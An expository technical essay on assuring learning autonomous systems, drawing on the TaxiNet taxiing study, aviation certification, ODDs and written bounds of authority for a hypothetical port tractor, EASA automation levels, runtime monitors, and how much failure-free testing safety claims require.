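# Assuring autonomous agents that learn, and keeping them within their authority

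## Why some agents must learn, and what it means to assure them

An *autonomous agent* is a machine or program that chooses its own actions with little or no human supervision. A *learning agent* is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data or experience. *Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as intended in its setting. Civil aviation has an excellent record of assuring conventional software, where engineers state in advance exactly what the software must do and then check that it does. Training produces behaviour that no engineer wrote down, so some of the evidence for comparable confidence in a learning agent has to come from other methods.

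### Taxiing an aircraft by camera

Boeing built an experimental system, TaxiNet, to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, a neural network (a large mathematical function whose numerical weights come from training on examples) estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-coded controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

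Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in more than 4,000 randomly chosen flight simulator runs in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, cloud type, rain and time of day. Because a run could start up to 8 metres from the runway centreline, they gave the system ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it, then required it to stay there until the run ended at thirty seconds. The system did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

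Every run took place under ordinary conditions in daylight, between 6 am and 6 pm. TaxiNet steered badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off near a point about 1,450 metres down the runway, where a second runway interrupts the painted markings. The oddest failures came on clear afternoons, and the team eventually suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. The failing cases all passed when the team gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, so the fault lay in the network.

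A careful engineer might have listed the crossing runway beforehand. The shadow is harder to foresee, because it matters only for some combinations of sun, cloud and camera position. The effect of cloud also depends on the time of day. TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus than under a clear sky at 8 am, but better at 2 pm. Ten settings for each of the six varied factors would give a million combinations, and those six leave out faded paint, snow and a dirty lens. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses the same kind of taxiing on a wet runway, at dusk and in low visibility, as one of several operating contexts.

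### The argument for learning

An open environment is one whose situations the designers cannot enumerate. Public roads are the usual example. Developers cannot foresee everything an automated vehicle will meet over its lifetime, and according to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) they can reduce this uncertainty but never remove it. This gap was tolerable when a qualified driver or pilot dealt with whatever the designers had left out. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that autonomy removes that person. The system must then behave sensibly in situations that nobody described to it, and the main way engineers can achieve this is to have it generalise from examples.

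Some agents must learn to perceive because nobody knows the rule for recognising what they see, not only because they meet so many situations. A thermostat meets infinitely many temperatures, but a one-line rule covers them all. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA's Goodloe uses the term *actionable specification* for a requirement precise enough that an engineer can derive from it what the output should be for a given input. Goodloe gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of birds. People recognise hummingbirds easily and can supply gigabytes of pictures, but they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels make one. The same is true of a centreline on wet concrete at dusk.

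One objection is that engineers can often simplify the environment instead. A factory owner can fence off a floor, fix the lighting and keep people out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which one safety property is the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker, which a monitor can check directly. Even for taxiing, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents three ways to estimate cross-track error without learning, using GPS, inertial sensors or conventional edge detection in the camera image. GPS was the preferred estimate. Goodloe likewise advises engineers to concentrate on systems for which they have actionable specifications, such as collision avoidance between aircraft.

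This seems right wherever somebody controls the place of work, and it considerably narrows the argument for learning without defeating it. GPS can drop out, and Cofer's inertial estimate needs one of the others for a starting point. Farrell and colleagues also describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables by sonar, without GPS, in currents that its designers can model only partly. The case for learning therefore holds for tasks in which simplifying the environment is impossible, as it is on the seabed, or costs more than the task is worth.

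The other, more troubling objection is that a learned model can itself fail in conditions its training did not cover. A difference between the training conditions and those the model now meets is called a *distribution shift*, and its effect can be drastic. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) compares several learned navigation systems on surface textures unlike those in their training. Two convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, succeeded in 0% of trials, with or without a laser range-finder. Extra sensing evidently does not solve the problem by itself, since adding the range-finder raised the best system's success rate from 44.2% to 58.4% but lowered another's from 26.8% to 7.4%.

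More training helps only up to a point. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on a wider variety of simulated images, and 82% of runs then met the requirement. They reached 86% by over-representing the troublesome stretches of runway in the training data, but performance on the rest of the runway got worse. When they instead trained the 82% version further with added images of the crossing, the success rate fell to 73%. Filling a gap in training data can therefore disturb behaviour that was already good, unlike adding a missing line to a rule book. The team judged the remaining 14% failure rate plainly too high for a safety-critical system, but noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody meant to deploy.

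Training also falls short of a guarantee in principle. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise its expected total reward. Designers can add a limit on expected violations, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a limit on the average does not protect every state the system enters. For example, an agent that breaks a rule once in a thousand runs still satisfies an average limit of one violation in five hundred runs.

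Handwritten rules also fail on the cases their writers forgot. A reviewer can sometimes notice a missing case by reading the rules, but not by reading a network's weights. If an environment is open enough that an agent must learn, its designers also lack a complete list of cases against which to check what the agent learned.

### How conventional certification works

Civil aviation's software guidance, DO-178C, is an example of a mature alternative. Engineers start from requirements and from safety analyses, which identify hazards and the ways components can fail. They refine both into a specification, then a design, then code. At each step they must show *traceability*, meaning that each piece of the result derives from something in the step before. Goodloe expresses the ideal as a logical condition. Let ψ describe the permitted starting conditions, φ the required result and S the system.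 S is correct if, whenever ψ is true and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ is true.

Software might, for example, be required to warn the crew when fuel falls below 500 kilograms. A reviewer can point to the line of code that makes the comparison, and a tester can try 499 and 501 kilograms, knowing in advance that only the first should set off the warning. Engineers then measure *coverage*, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. For the most critical software, the tests must make every decision, and every condition within a decision, come out both true and false. If no test reached a branch, then a test or a requirement is missing, or somebody wrote code that nobody asked for. Cofer sums up the aim as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

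All this assumes that the requirements are good. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), note that DO-178 takes the requirements from earlier stages of the work as correct and complete. We therefore distinguish *verification*, which establishes that a system meets its stated requirements, from *validation*, which establishes that the requirements and the system suit the real purpose.

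For TaxiNet, counting the runs that met the 1.5-metre rule is verification, and judging whether 1.5 metres is the right rule is validation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* separates the functional objective of tracking the centreline from the safety objective of not going off the side of the runway. With the original TaxiNet, about 45% of runs failed the tracking requirement, and in roughly a fifth of those the aircraft also left the runway.

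Verification and validation both supply evidence for assurance. *Certification* is a further step, in which an authority formally decides that a product meets the applicable rules. A system can have strong evidence but no certificate because the authority has not yet settled what evidence it will accept. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes aircraft designers in roughly that position, where they must develop new assurance methods and agree on them with the regulator project by project.

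### What learning breaks

Much of the conventional scheme still applies. The FAA's general rules require a system to perform its intended function and its designers to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level, and the FAA expects these rules to remain adequate for trained models. Engineers can also still verify that a chip and its software compute a given network correctly.

The trouble starts with traceability. A designer normally derives each detailed requirement from a broader one and can explain the connection. The FAA writes that a trained network breaks those links, because the most detailed statement of what the network should do is the network itself. It may consist of thousands of weights, and no particular weight corresponds to the requirement "stay within 1.5 metres".

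The requirements are also incomplete. Boeing could say that TaxiNet's estimate should match the aircraft's true position, but nobody could describe, in terms of pixels, all the images for which it had to match.

Test coverage also loses its meaning for a neural network, which has hardly any branches and performs much the same arithmetic on every image. Goodloe notes that testers can easily activate every neuron and learn little from doing so. They might achieve full coverage of TaxiNet with a handful of morning pictures, none of which contains an afternoon shadow.

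Engineers are then left mostly with scores on images held back from training. Those scores matter, but Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* why they are not enough. A model may have learned the geometry of runways, or just some haze or colouring that happened to accompany the right answers, and test data alone cannot readily show which. Engineers usually assume that training, test and operating data all come from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this the closed-world assumption, and it fails in open environments.

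With its weights fixed, a system like TaxiNet should produce the same estimate from the same image every time. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) stresses that DO-178C presumes this repeatability, but its treatment of machine learning as non-deterministic by design is too sweeping for such a system. The relation between the requirement and the behaviour is still statistical. Engineers can measure how often the estimate is close to the truth, but they cannot derive from the design that it must be.

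The machine-learning development process also conflicts with aviation standards. Teams repeatedly collect data, train and test, but the standards call for them to complete and document each phase before starting the next. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Formal proof, monitoring in operation and restrictions on the system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives.

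### Locked models and learning in operation

TaxiNet was one of the test cases in Assured Autonomy, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The programme responded to another assumption in existing methods, which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page describes as the presumption that a system does not learn and evolve once it is deployed. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) had made a similar point to NASA in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*: civil certification depends on completely specifying correct behaviour, and verifying it, before operation begins.

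DARPA's aim was *continual assurance*. Developers would make a provisional judgement at design time that a system was safe and worked correctly, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that judgement in service as the system and its surroundings changed. The programme set out to produce public tools for this and to test them mainly on military vehicles. The Collins Aerospace team, for example, worked on methods for analysing learned components and on run-time assurance, which means watching a system in operation and overriding its commands when necessary. *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu's summary of separate workshops held in 2019 and 2020, reports the same general conclusion, that assurance depends on context and is "not once and for all".

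TaxiNet's weights stayed fixed throughout those failed runs, so it was not learning while it operated. Problems of traceability, coverage and unfamiliar conditions arise for any trained model, and changing the model in service adds others.

A *locked model* is a trained model whose parameters stay fixed in operation until someone approves a new version. *Learning in operation* means changing the parameters while the system is in use. The FAA makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. A developer can assess a locked model before release and assess each retrained version again, although conditions may still drift away from those the assessment covered. With learning in operation, nobody can approve every version, so assurance has to address the learning process itself. The FAA regards that as a research topic and warns that such a system may adapt in ways that degrade its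 performance.

Wilkinson and colleagues give two reasons why the difficulty is so hard to overcome. The parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many possible versions of the system, too many to review or test. Testers also cannot always tell whether an output is correct, because the correct output may depend on an internal state that they cannot observe and that the system reached through its past experience.

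A system trained by reinforcement learning may or may not keep learning after it is deployed. Goodloe describes reinforcement learning as happening during deployment, but developers can also use it beforehand and then lock the result. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) analyses a car's braking controller that was trained this way and then treated as a finished component.

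As a reason to accept the extra difficulty of learning in operation, Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of flight controls that adjust to a failure or to damage. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) makes the broader case that systems able to learn for themselves could work in changing or poorly understood surroundings, including people's homes. The argument for training from examples is not enough to justify learning in operation, because a locked model can already generalise to a runway that was absent from its training images. The further premise needed is that the machine or its environment will change in ways earlier training cannot cover, and too quickly to wait for an approved update.

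### Competence and permission

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a learning agent, locked or not, needs to know whether it acts well in conditions nobody foresaw and whether it stays within its *bounds of authority*. These bounds are the tasks, actions, places and conditions permitted by someone entitled to set them.

An agent can do its task well and still exceed its authority, or stay within its authority and do the task badly. An aircraft might follow a centreline perfectly onto a runway that air traffic control had not cleared it to enter. Another might never enter a forbidden area but stop at every shadow and block the runway for everyone else. Cofer's taxiing demonstration had to address both problems, because it required the aircraft to stay on the pavement and avoid unnecessary stops. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems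 with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the complete system stays within its operational constraints.

Permission is often easier than competence to express in a form that software can check. Goodloe contrasts an autopilot that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, with a classifier that must recognise a Persian cat. A monitor can check the aircraft's position against the boundary during flight, but it has no comparable reference for checking the classifier's answer. Engineers may therefore be able to enforce a limit on a learned component even when they cannot prove its competence. Enforcing the limit still depends on accurate measurement. If the aircraft's position comes from the same camera and network that steer it, an afternoon shadow can make both the steering and the check fail.

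## How an agent's authority is written down

Software can enforce a limit only if somebody has stated it in terms that the software's sensors can measure. Training does not supply these limits. For example, a network that has learned to drive well has no record of which roads its owner may use, so whoever grants the authority has to write down its limits outside the model.

Take a port that wants a driverless tractor to haul container trailers between the quay and the storage stacks. The tractor and its figures are imaginary, but regulators already ask for statements of this kind. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 that asks applicants for a *concept of operations*. It should list the users, their goals, the division of tasks between person and machine, the expected scenarios and the operating limits. The port's version might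 start like this:

| Layer | The port's instruction |
|---|---|
| Task | Move trailers between berths 1–3 and stacks A–F |
| Conditions | Use marked yard roads between 06:00 and 22:00, with visibility above 50 metres and wind below 60 km/h |
| Physical limits | Stay inside the yard, keep to 25 km/h and slow down near people |
| Forbidden actions | Never drive under a hanging container or release a trailer while moving |
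| Asking a person | If something blocks the way, wait a little, then call the control room |
| Changes | A shift supervisor may tighten any limit, but only the safety manager may loosen one |

### Conditions and changes

Engineers of automated road vehicles call the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work its *operational design domain* (ODD). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which covers weather, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The industry standard OpenODD sorts these conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects. EASA adds that the permitted range of one condition may depend on another. The port might accept 60 km/h winds for loaded containers but only 40 km/h for empty ones, which blow over more easily.

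An ODD describes what the designers built the machine to handle, while the owner decides what it has permission to do. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD requires the manufacturer to supply the ODD and makes the operator responsible for staying within it. The operator may also set stricter limits, so the port's tractor could be capable of working at 3 am but not have permission to do so.

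A single ODD for a whole site can be too coarse. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own protective system. The quay, where cranes swing loads overhead, could have different limits from the long roads between stacks. The tractor would then need a reliable way to determine which limits applied.

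The rule on changes is easy to forget. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), an essay by Eding Yi, proposes that aviation record who defined a system's priorities, who approved them and who could change them. Yi also asks whether a permission remains valid when the weather, the data or the software changes. In the port, the supervisor can act quickly when a road floods, but a manager in a hurry cannot raise the speed limit through the supervisor. The tractor's own software should not be able to edit its limits, and ordinary access rights can prevent it from doing so.

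### Turning sentences into conditions

The rule "Stay inside the yard" doesn't specify which part of the vehicle has to stay inside. Let *b* be the distance in metres from the yard boundary to the nearest corner of the tractor or its trailer, negative if a corner is outside. The port can then require *b* ≥ 1. If the position measurement may be wrong by half a metre, the monitor should act when the measured value of *b* falls to 1.5.

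The rule "slow down near people" needs a number for "slow" and a number for "near". Suppose the port chooses 7 km/h and 15 metres. If *v* is the speed in km/h and *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person, the rule becomes *d* ≥ 15 or *v* ≤ 7.

The rule "Wait a little, then call the control room" needs a clock. Let *t* be the number of seconds the tractor has stood behind an obstruction without calling. The clock returns to zero when the tractor calls or moves off, and the rule is *t* ≤ 60. No single camera image could show whether the tractor had obeyed this rule, so the information the monitor checks must include the clock reading.

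Engineers usually write such limits in one common form. They collect everything relevant about the present moment into a *state*, *x*, which here includes position, speed, distance to the nearest person and the clock. For each limit they define a function *g*(*x*) that is zero or positive when the state respects the limit and negative when it breaks it:

- boundary: *g*₁(*x*) = *b* − 1
- top speed: *g*₂(*x*) = 25 − *v*
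- speed near people: *g*₃(*x*) = max(*d* − 15, 7 − *v*)
- calling for help: *g*₄(*x*) = 60 − *t*

The maximum in *g*₃ expresses "or", because the larger of two numbers is at least zero whenever either of them is. At 12 km/h and 10 metres from a person, both numbers are −5 and the tractor has broken the rule. At 5 km/h and the same distance, the numbers are −5 and 2, so the tractor has not broken the rule.

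The *constraint set* contains all the states that break no stated limit at this moment:

*C* = { *x* : *gᵢ*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every limit *i* }

A state belongs to *C* if it breaks no limit at that moment. A tractor two metres from the boundary and heading straight for it at 25 km/h is still in *C*, but it needs about eight metres to stop under firm braking of 3 metres per second squared. It is therefore outside the *safe set*, the smaller group of states from which a controller can keep the tractor within its limits indefinitely.

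Some prohibitions concern commands as well as states. To stop the tractor from releasing a trailer while moving, the monitor must intercept the release command and reject it unless *v* = 0.

### Permission and safety

An action can be permitted and still be dangerous. The tractor might drive at 20 km/h along a marked road, within all the port's limits, when oil has leaked across a bend. A monitor that checks boundaries and speeds will miss the oil. An action can also be harmless but forbidden, such as taking a short cut through an empty customs lane, and a monitor that predicts collisions will not prevent it.

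Researchers have built both kinds of monitor for cars. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples include REDriver, which checks a car's proposed path against Chinese traffic law, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which aims to stop the car from creating dangerous situations. Running both would cover more than running either alone, but they would not be independent because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, monitors of this sort rely on the same picture of the surroundings as the main driving system. If that picture omits a pedestrian, both checks can pass.

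*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a system may perform worse outside its ODD without causing a safety problem. For example, if visibility in the port falls to 45 metres, a tractor moving at walking pace may endanger nobody. The port still has good reason to stop it, because nobody has gathered evidence about how it drives in such fog.

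Permission and safety can also conflict. Suppose the tractor can avoid a person only by crossing the yard boundary. Whether it should cross depends on what is on the other side, which could be grass or a public road. The port has to decide this beforehand because the tractor will have perhaps a second to act.

### Dividing authority between person and machine

The port must also decide when the tractor can act on its own judgement. In its guidance on people working with AI, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Authority in this sense is narrower than the bounds of authority, which also cover what nobody on the team may do. For example, a tractor could set its own speed without approval and still not be allowed to exceed 25 km/h.

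EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) sorted aviation systems into three levels by the role left to the person. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also describes a Level 0, for systems that process information without interacting with the user or feeding into a decision. The table adds the subdivisions from the 2024 concept paper. The tractor examples are illustrations, since EASA's scheme applies to aviation.

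| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person | In the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Unaffected | Software logs tyre wear |
| 1A | Helps a person take in or analyse information | Full | A display highlights people for a human driver |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Full | Software suggests a route and the driver chooses |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Full | The tractor drives while an operator checks each decision |
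| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with a person | Partial | Tractor and operator reassign tasks as work proceeds |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, after an alert | One operator covers twenty tractors and responds to alarms |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable | Nobody watches |

A system's level is set by the most independent thing it can do and stays the same throughout its service, but the tasks assigned to it may change from moment to moment. EASA separates the *allocation scheme*, which covers every task that could be assigned to the system or the person, from the *allocation pattern*, which is how those tasks are assigned now. For example, a system that manages altitude might control only speed during the cruise, but speed, flaps, thrust and attitude during the initial climb. At Level 2A the designers fix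 these patterns in advance, and at Level 2B the person and the system can rearrange them.

EASA also rules out giving the same task to both at once. For a tractor under a crane, the written authority should state whether the crane driver or the tractor decides when to pull away.

The biggest change comes between Levels 2B and 3A, where what EASA calls advanced automation begins. At Level 2 a person can intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3A the system has full authority to decide and act, and the person overrides it only when safety or security requires it. EASA gives the example of an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. That operator will probably miss a problem that triggers no alert. The written limits or the alert conditions must therefore cover much of what an attentive supervisor would have caught.

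EASA's 2023 roadmap used Level 3B to mean decisions that a person cannot override, for instance after a drone loses its control link, while its 2024 paper used it to mean that no user takes part. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to Level 3, for operations in which the person is remote or absent. According to a blog post about the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the guidance includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. Somebody would then have to specify what that system should watch for.

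The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to much of this. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it insists that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority. Taken literally, this position would allow Level 1 and the part of Level 2A in which the system only carries out a person's decision.

Such a rule may not always help. In an essay for the World Economic Forum, Yi argues that somebody who is responsible on paper may lack the time, information or controls to change what happens, and that approving every decision by hand could create risks. Yi would instead sort decisions into those that a machine may take, those that a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that a machine may take alone and people review afterwards. This seems better for the port, where one operator could not follow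 twenty tractors closely. It leaves open who answers for a bad decision, a question that EASA lists for authorities to raise with applicants.

### How written limits fail

Some limits fail because they use terms that the sensors cannot measure. A trained network has to infer from the tractor's camera images whether a person is present, and the inference can be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never determined where she was heading. A rule about pedestrians would have been no use because the system did not recognise her as one.

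The port can rewrite the rule so that it depends less on recognition. *d* could be the distance to any object that is not on the yard map, whether it is a person or a pallet. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar safety system, which surrounds unclassified objects with a cautious margin. The drawback is that the tractor will also slow down for harmless objects, such as windblown cardboard. The port could also change the tractor's job by fencing people out of some roads. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a shuttle bus no longer needs sophisticated perception when it runs on its own isolated track.

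Conditions raise the same difficulty. A harbour master understands "visibility above 50 metres", but the network receives only pixels. EASA therefore asks for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* warns that the boundaries of the two domains do not always match. For example, visibility could be 80 metres, well above the port's minimum, while low sun on wet concrete produces images unlike any in the training data.

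Limits can also conflict. Suppose a railway crosses the yard, and the port adds two rules: never stop on the crossing, and stop at once if a person steps within five metres ahead. If somebody steps that close while the tractor is on the crossing, no command satisfies both rules. Before release, engineers can search for states in which every available command breaks some limit. They then have to rank the rules, and the right ranking may depend on a fact that neither rule mentions, such as whether a train is coming.

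The expert systems of the 1980s, which drew conclusions from hand-written rules rather than machine learning, also had this problem. Rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete when combined, and Bloomfield and Rushby count this among the reasons these systems declined.

Missing rules are harder to find than conflicting ones, because engineers can only compare rules that someone has written. Missing rules are also more likely when an agent learns, because its permission has to cover the same open-ended conditions that call for a trained model. Adding cases as they come up helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that difficult cases do not become rarer as engineers consider more of them.

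### What to do about the unlisted case

No list will be complete, so the port needs a default for whatever its list omits. For operating conditions, OpenODD offers a restrictive mode, which excludes anything unlisted, and a permissive mode, which includes it. The writers can choose one mode for the whole ODD or set it separately for each attribute. The port has the same choice for actions, but it could also give the agent general principles and let it work out what they require.

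A fire engine might come up behind the tractor on a narrow road, where the tractor can let it pass only by pulling onto the gravel verge, which is inside the yard but is not a marked road. The case is plausible, since Bloomfield and Rushby mention that the city of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders.

If the port forbids anything it has not listed, the tractor stays on the road and blocks the fire engine. This default makes checking simple and keeps the tractor out of places nobody has assessed. But it also makes the tractor stop and call the control room often, and stopping in the wrong place sometimes causes harm.

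If the port permits whatever it has not forbidden, the tractor may pull over. It may also overtake on the verge, or park in a dangerous-goods bay that the drafters forgot to mention. This default keeps work moving, but the port finds the gaps in its rules through incidents. It is tolerable where mistakes do little harm and can be undone, but a poor choice for a vehicle that weighs many tonnes.

A principle such as "avoid harm and give way to emergency services" would cover the fire engine even if nobody had foreseen it. Bloomfield and Rushby examine several sources of such principles, including law, human ethics and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov ranked protecting people above obeying orders, and obeying orders above self-preservation. His stories are often about the unintended consequences of these laws.

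Ethical principles can also support opposite actions. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a self-driving car can either hit a vehicle that has crossed against the lights or swerve onto a pavement full of pedestrians. A duty of care towards its passengers might favour swerving, while fairness to the pedestrians, who never accepted the risks of car travel, might favour hitting the vehicle.

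They object mainly on practical grounds. A monitor can apply "avoid harm" only if it has an accurate model of the situation and of its own part in it, and building that model generally takes the same kind of AI that the monitor is meant to check. They conclude that monitors based on ethics and other general rules can give only weak assurance. They were writing mostly about general-purpose AI, whose uses nobody can list in full. A port tractor has a much narrower job, but it would still have to recognise a fire engine and judge whether the verge was clear, and no simple check could confirm that it had done either correctly.

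The port can set different defaults for different things. It can list the permitted places and actions and forbid the rest, because those lists are short and mistakes are serious. It can treat any unknown object as a person. General principles are more useful to the people who draft the limits and to the operator who answers the tractor's calls, because these people can recognise a fire engine and understand why it matters.

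That arrangement would let the fire engine through only if the operator could open the verge, but under the port's rule on changes, only the safety manager may loosen a limit. The tractor also waits a minute before it has to call anyone. The port should therefore give the operator on duty a narrow emergency power, with a review afterwards, and require the tractor to call at once when a vehicle behind it sounds a siren.

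## What testing and proof can show before release

Before the port's tractor starts work, its owner needs evidence that it will keep to the written limits. The most direct way to get this evidence is to run the tractor in realistic conditions and count its failures. This works well unless the required failure rate is very low. Testing for the rates that people expect of aircraft and cars can take impractically long, so engineers also use simulation and mathematical proof.

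### How much failure-free running a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in any given hour, and the hours are independent of each other. Its chance of getting through one hour is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting through *n* hours is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that bad could still produce a clean record by luck. Testers who want a confidence level *C*, such as 95%, therefore run the system for long enough that this luck has a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

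(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

If a test runs without any failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is very nearly 3 divided by the number of hours tested. Testers therefore need about 3,000 hours without failure to support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand hours.

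| Claim, at 95% confidence | *p* | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial vehicle: at most one failure per 1,000 miles | 10⁻³ per mile | 3,000 miles |
| Car: no more reported injuries than human drivers | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ per mile | 3.9 million miles |
| Car: no more deaths than human drivers | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile | 275 million miles |
| Aircraft: at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours |

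The aircraft figure is the best-known target in the field. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why it is less extreme than it looks. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But 3 billion hours is about 342,000 years of nonstop flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand.

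The road figures come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The report starts from the 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Just to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers, a developer would have to test them for 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

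The 95% means that a system failing at rate *p* or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

The formula also depends on three assumptions. The trials must be independent, so a thousand laps of the same sunny road count for much less than a thousand miles of varied driving. The software must stay unchanged, since an update weakens the evidence from earlier versions. The conditions in service must match those of the test, so summer tests can't support a claim about winter. The last two assumptions are especially hard to meet with learning agents, because developers keep retraining them and use them where conditions are hard to list.

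### Whether other evidence can shorten the test

Two papers from 1993 set out the limit on what testing can show about conventional software, and nobody has found a way around it for learned software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If testers ran ten copies continuously, they would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure.

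Littlewood and Strigini also examined a common shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% by the sixth bug. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs appear less often as the program improves. They also mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

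Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a *prior*, what the assessor believed before the test, and updates it with the results. They found that, for an assessor with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Such an assessor would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing to give the system an even chance of surviving a billion more. An assessor who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of surviving a million must have more or less believed that before the test.

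Bayesians reply that assessors usually know something beforehand. For instance, engineers may have verified a car's simple emergency-braking system by conventional means. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much such knowledge could help. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. They assigned the other 10% to the case that would make the final conclusion weakest, in which the car is only just worse than human drivers.

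The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car and needs 19 to 1 (95%), so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Let *p* be the human death rate and *ε* the rate for the hundred-times-safer car. After *n* miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(*n*(*p* − *ε*)), because a car at the human rate would probably have killed someone sooner. That factor reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

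An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, while one who starts at 95% needs no miles. The result depends heavily on whether the assessor can justify the starting figure.

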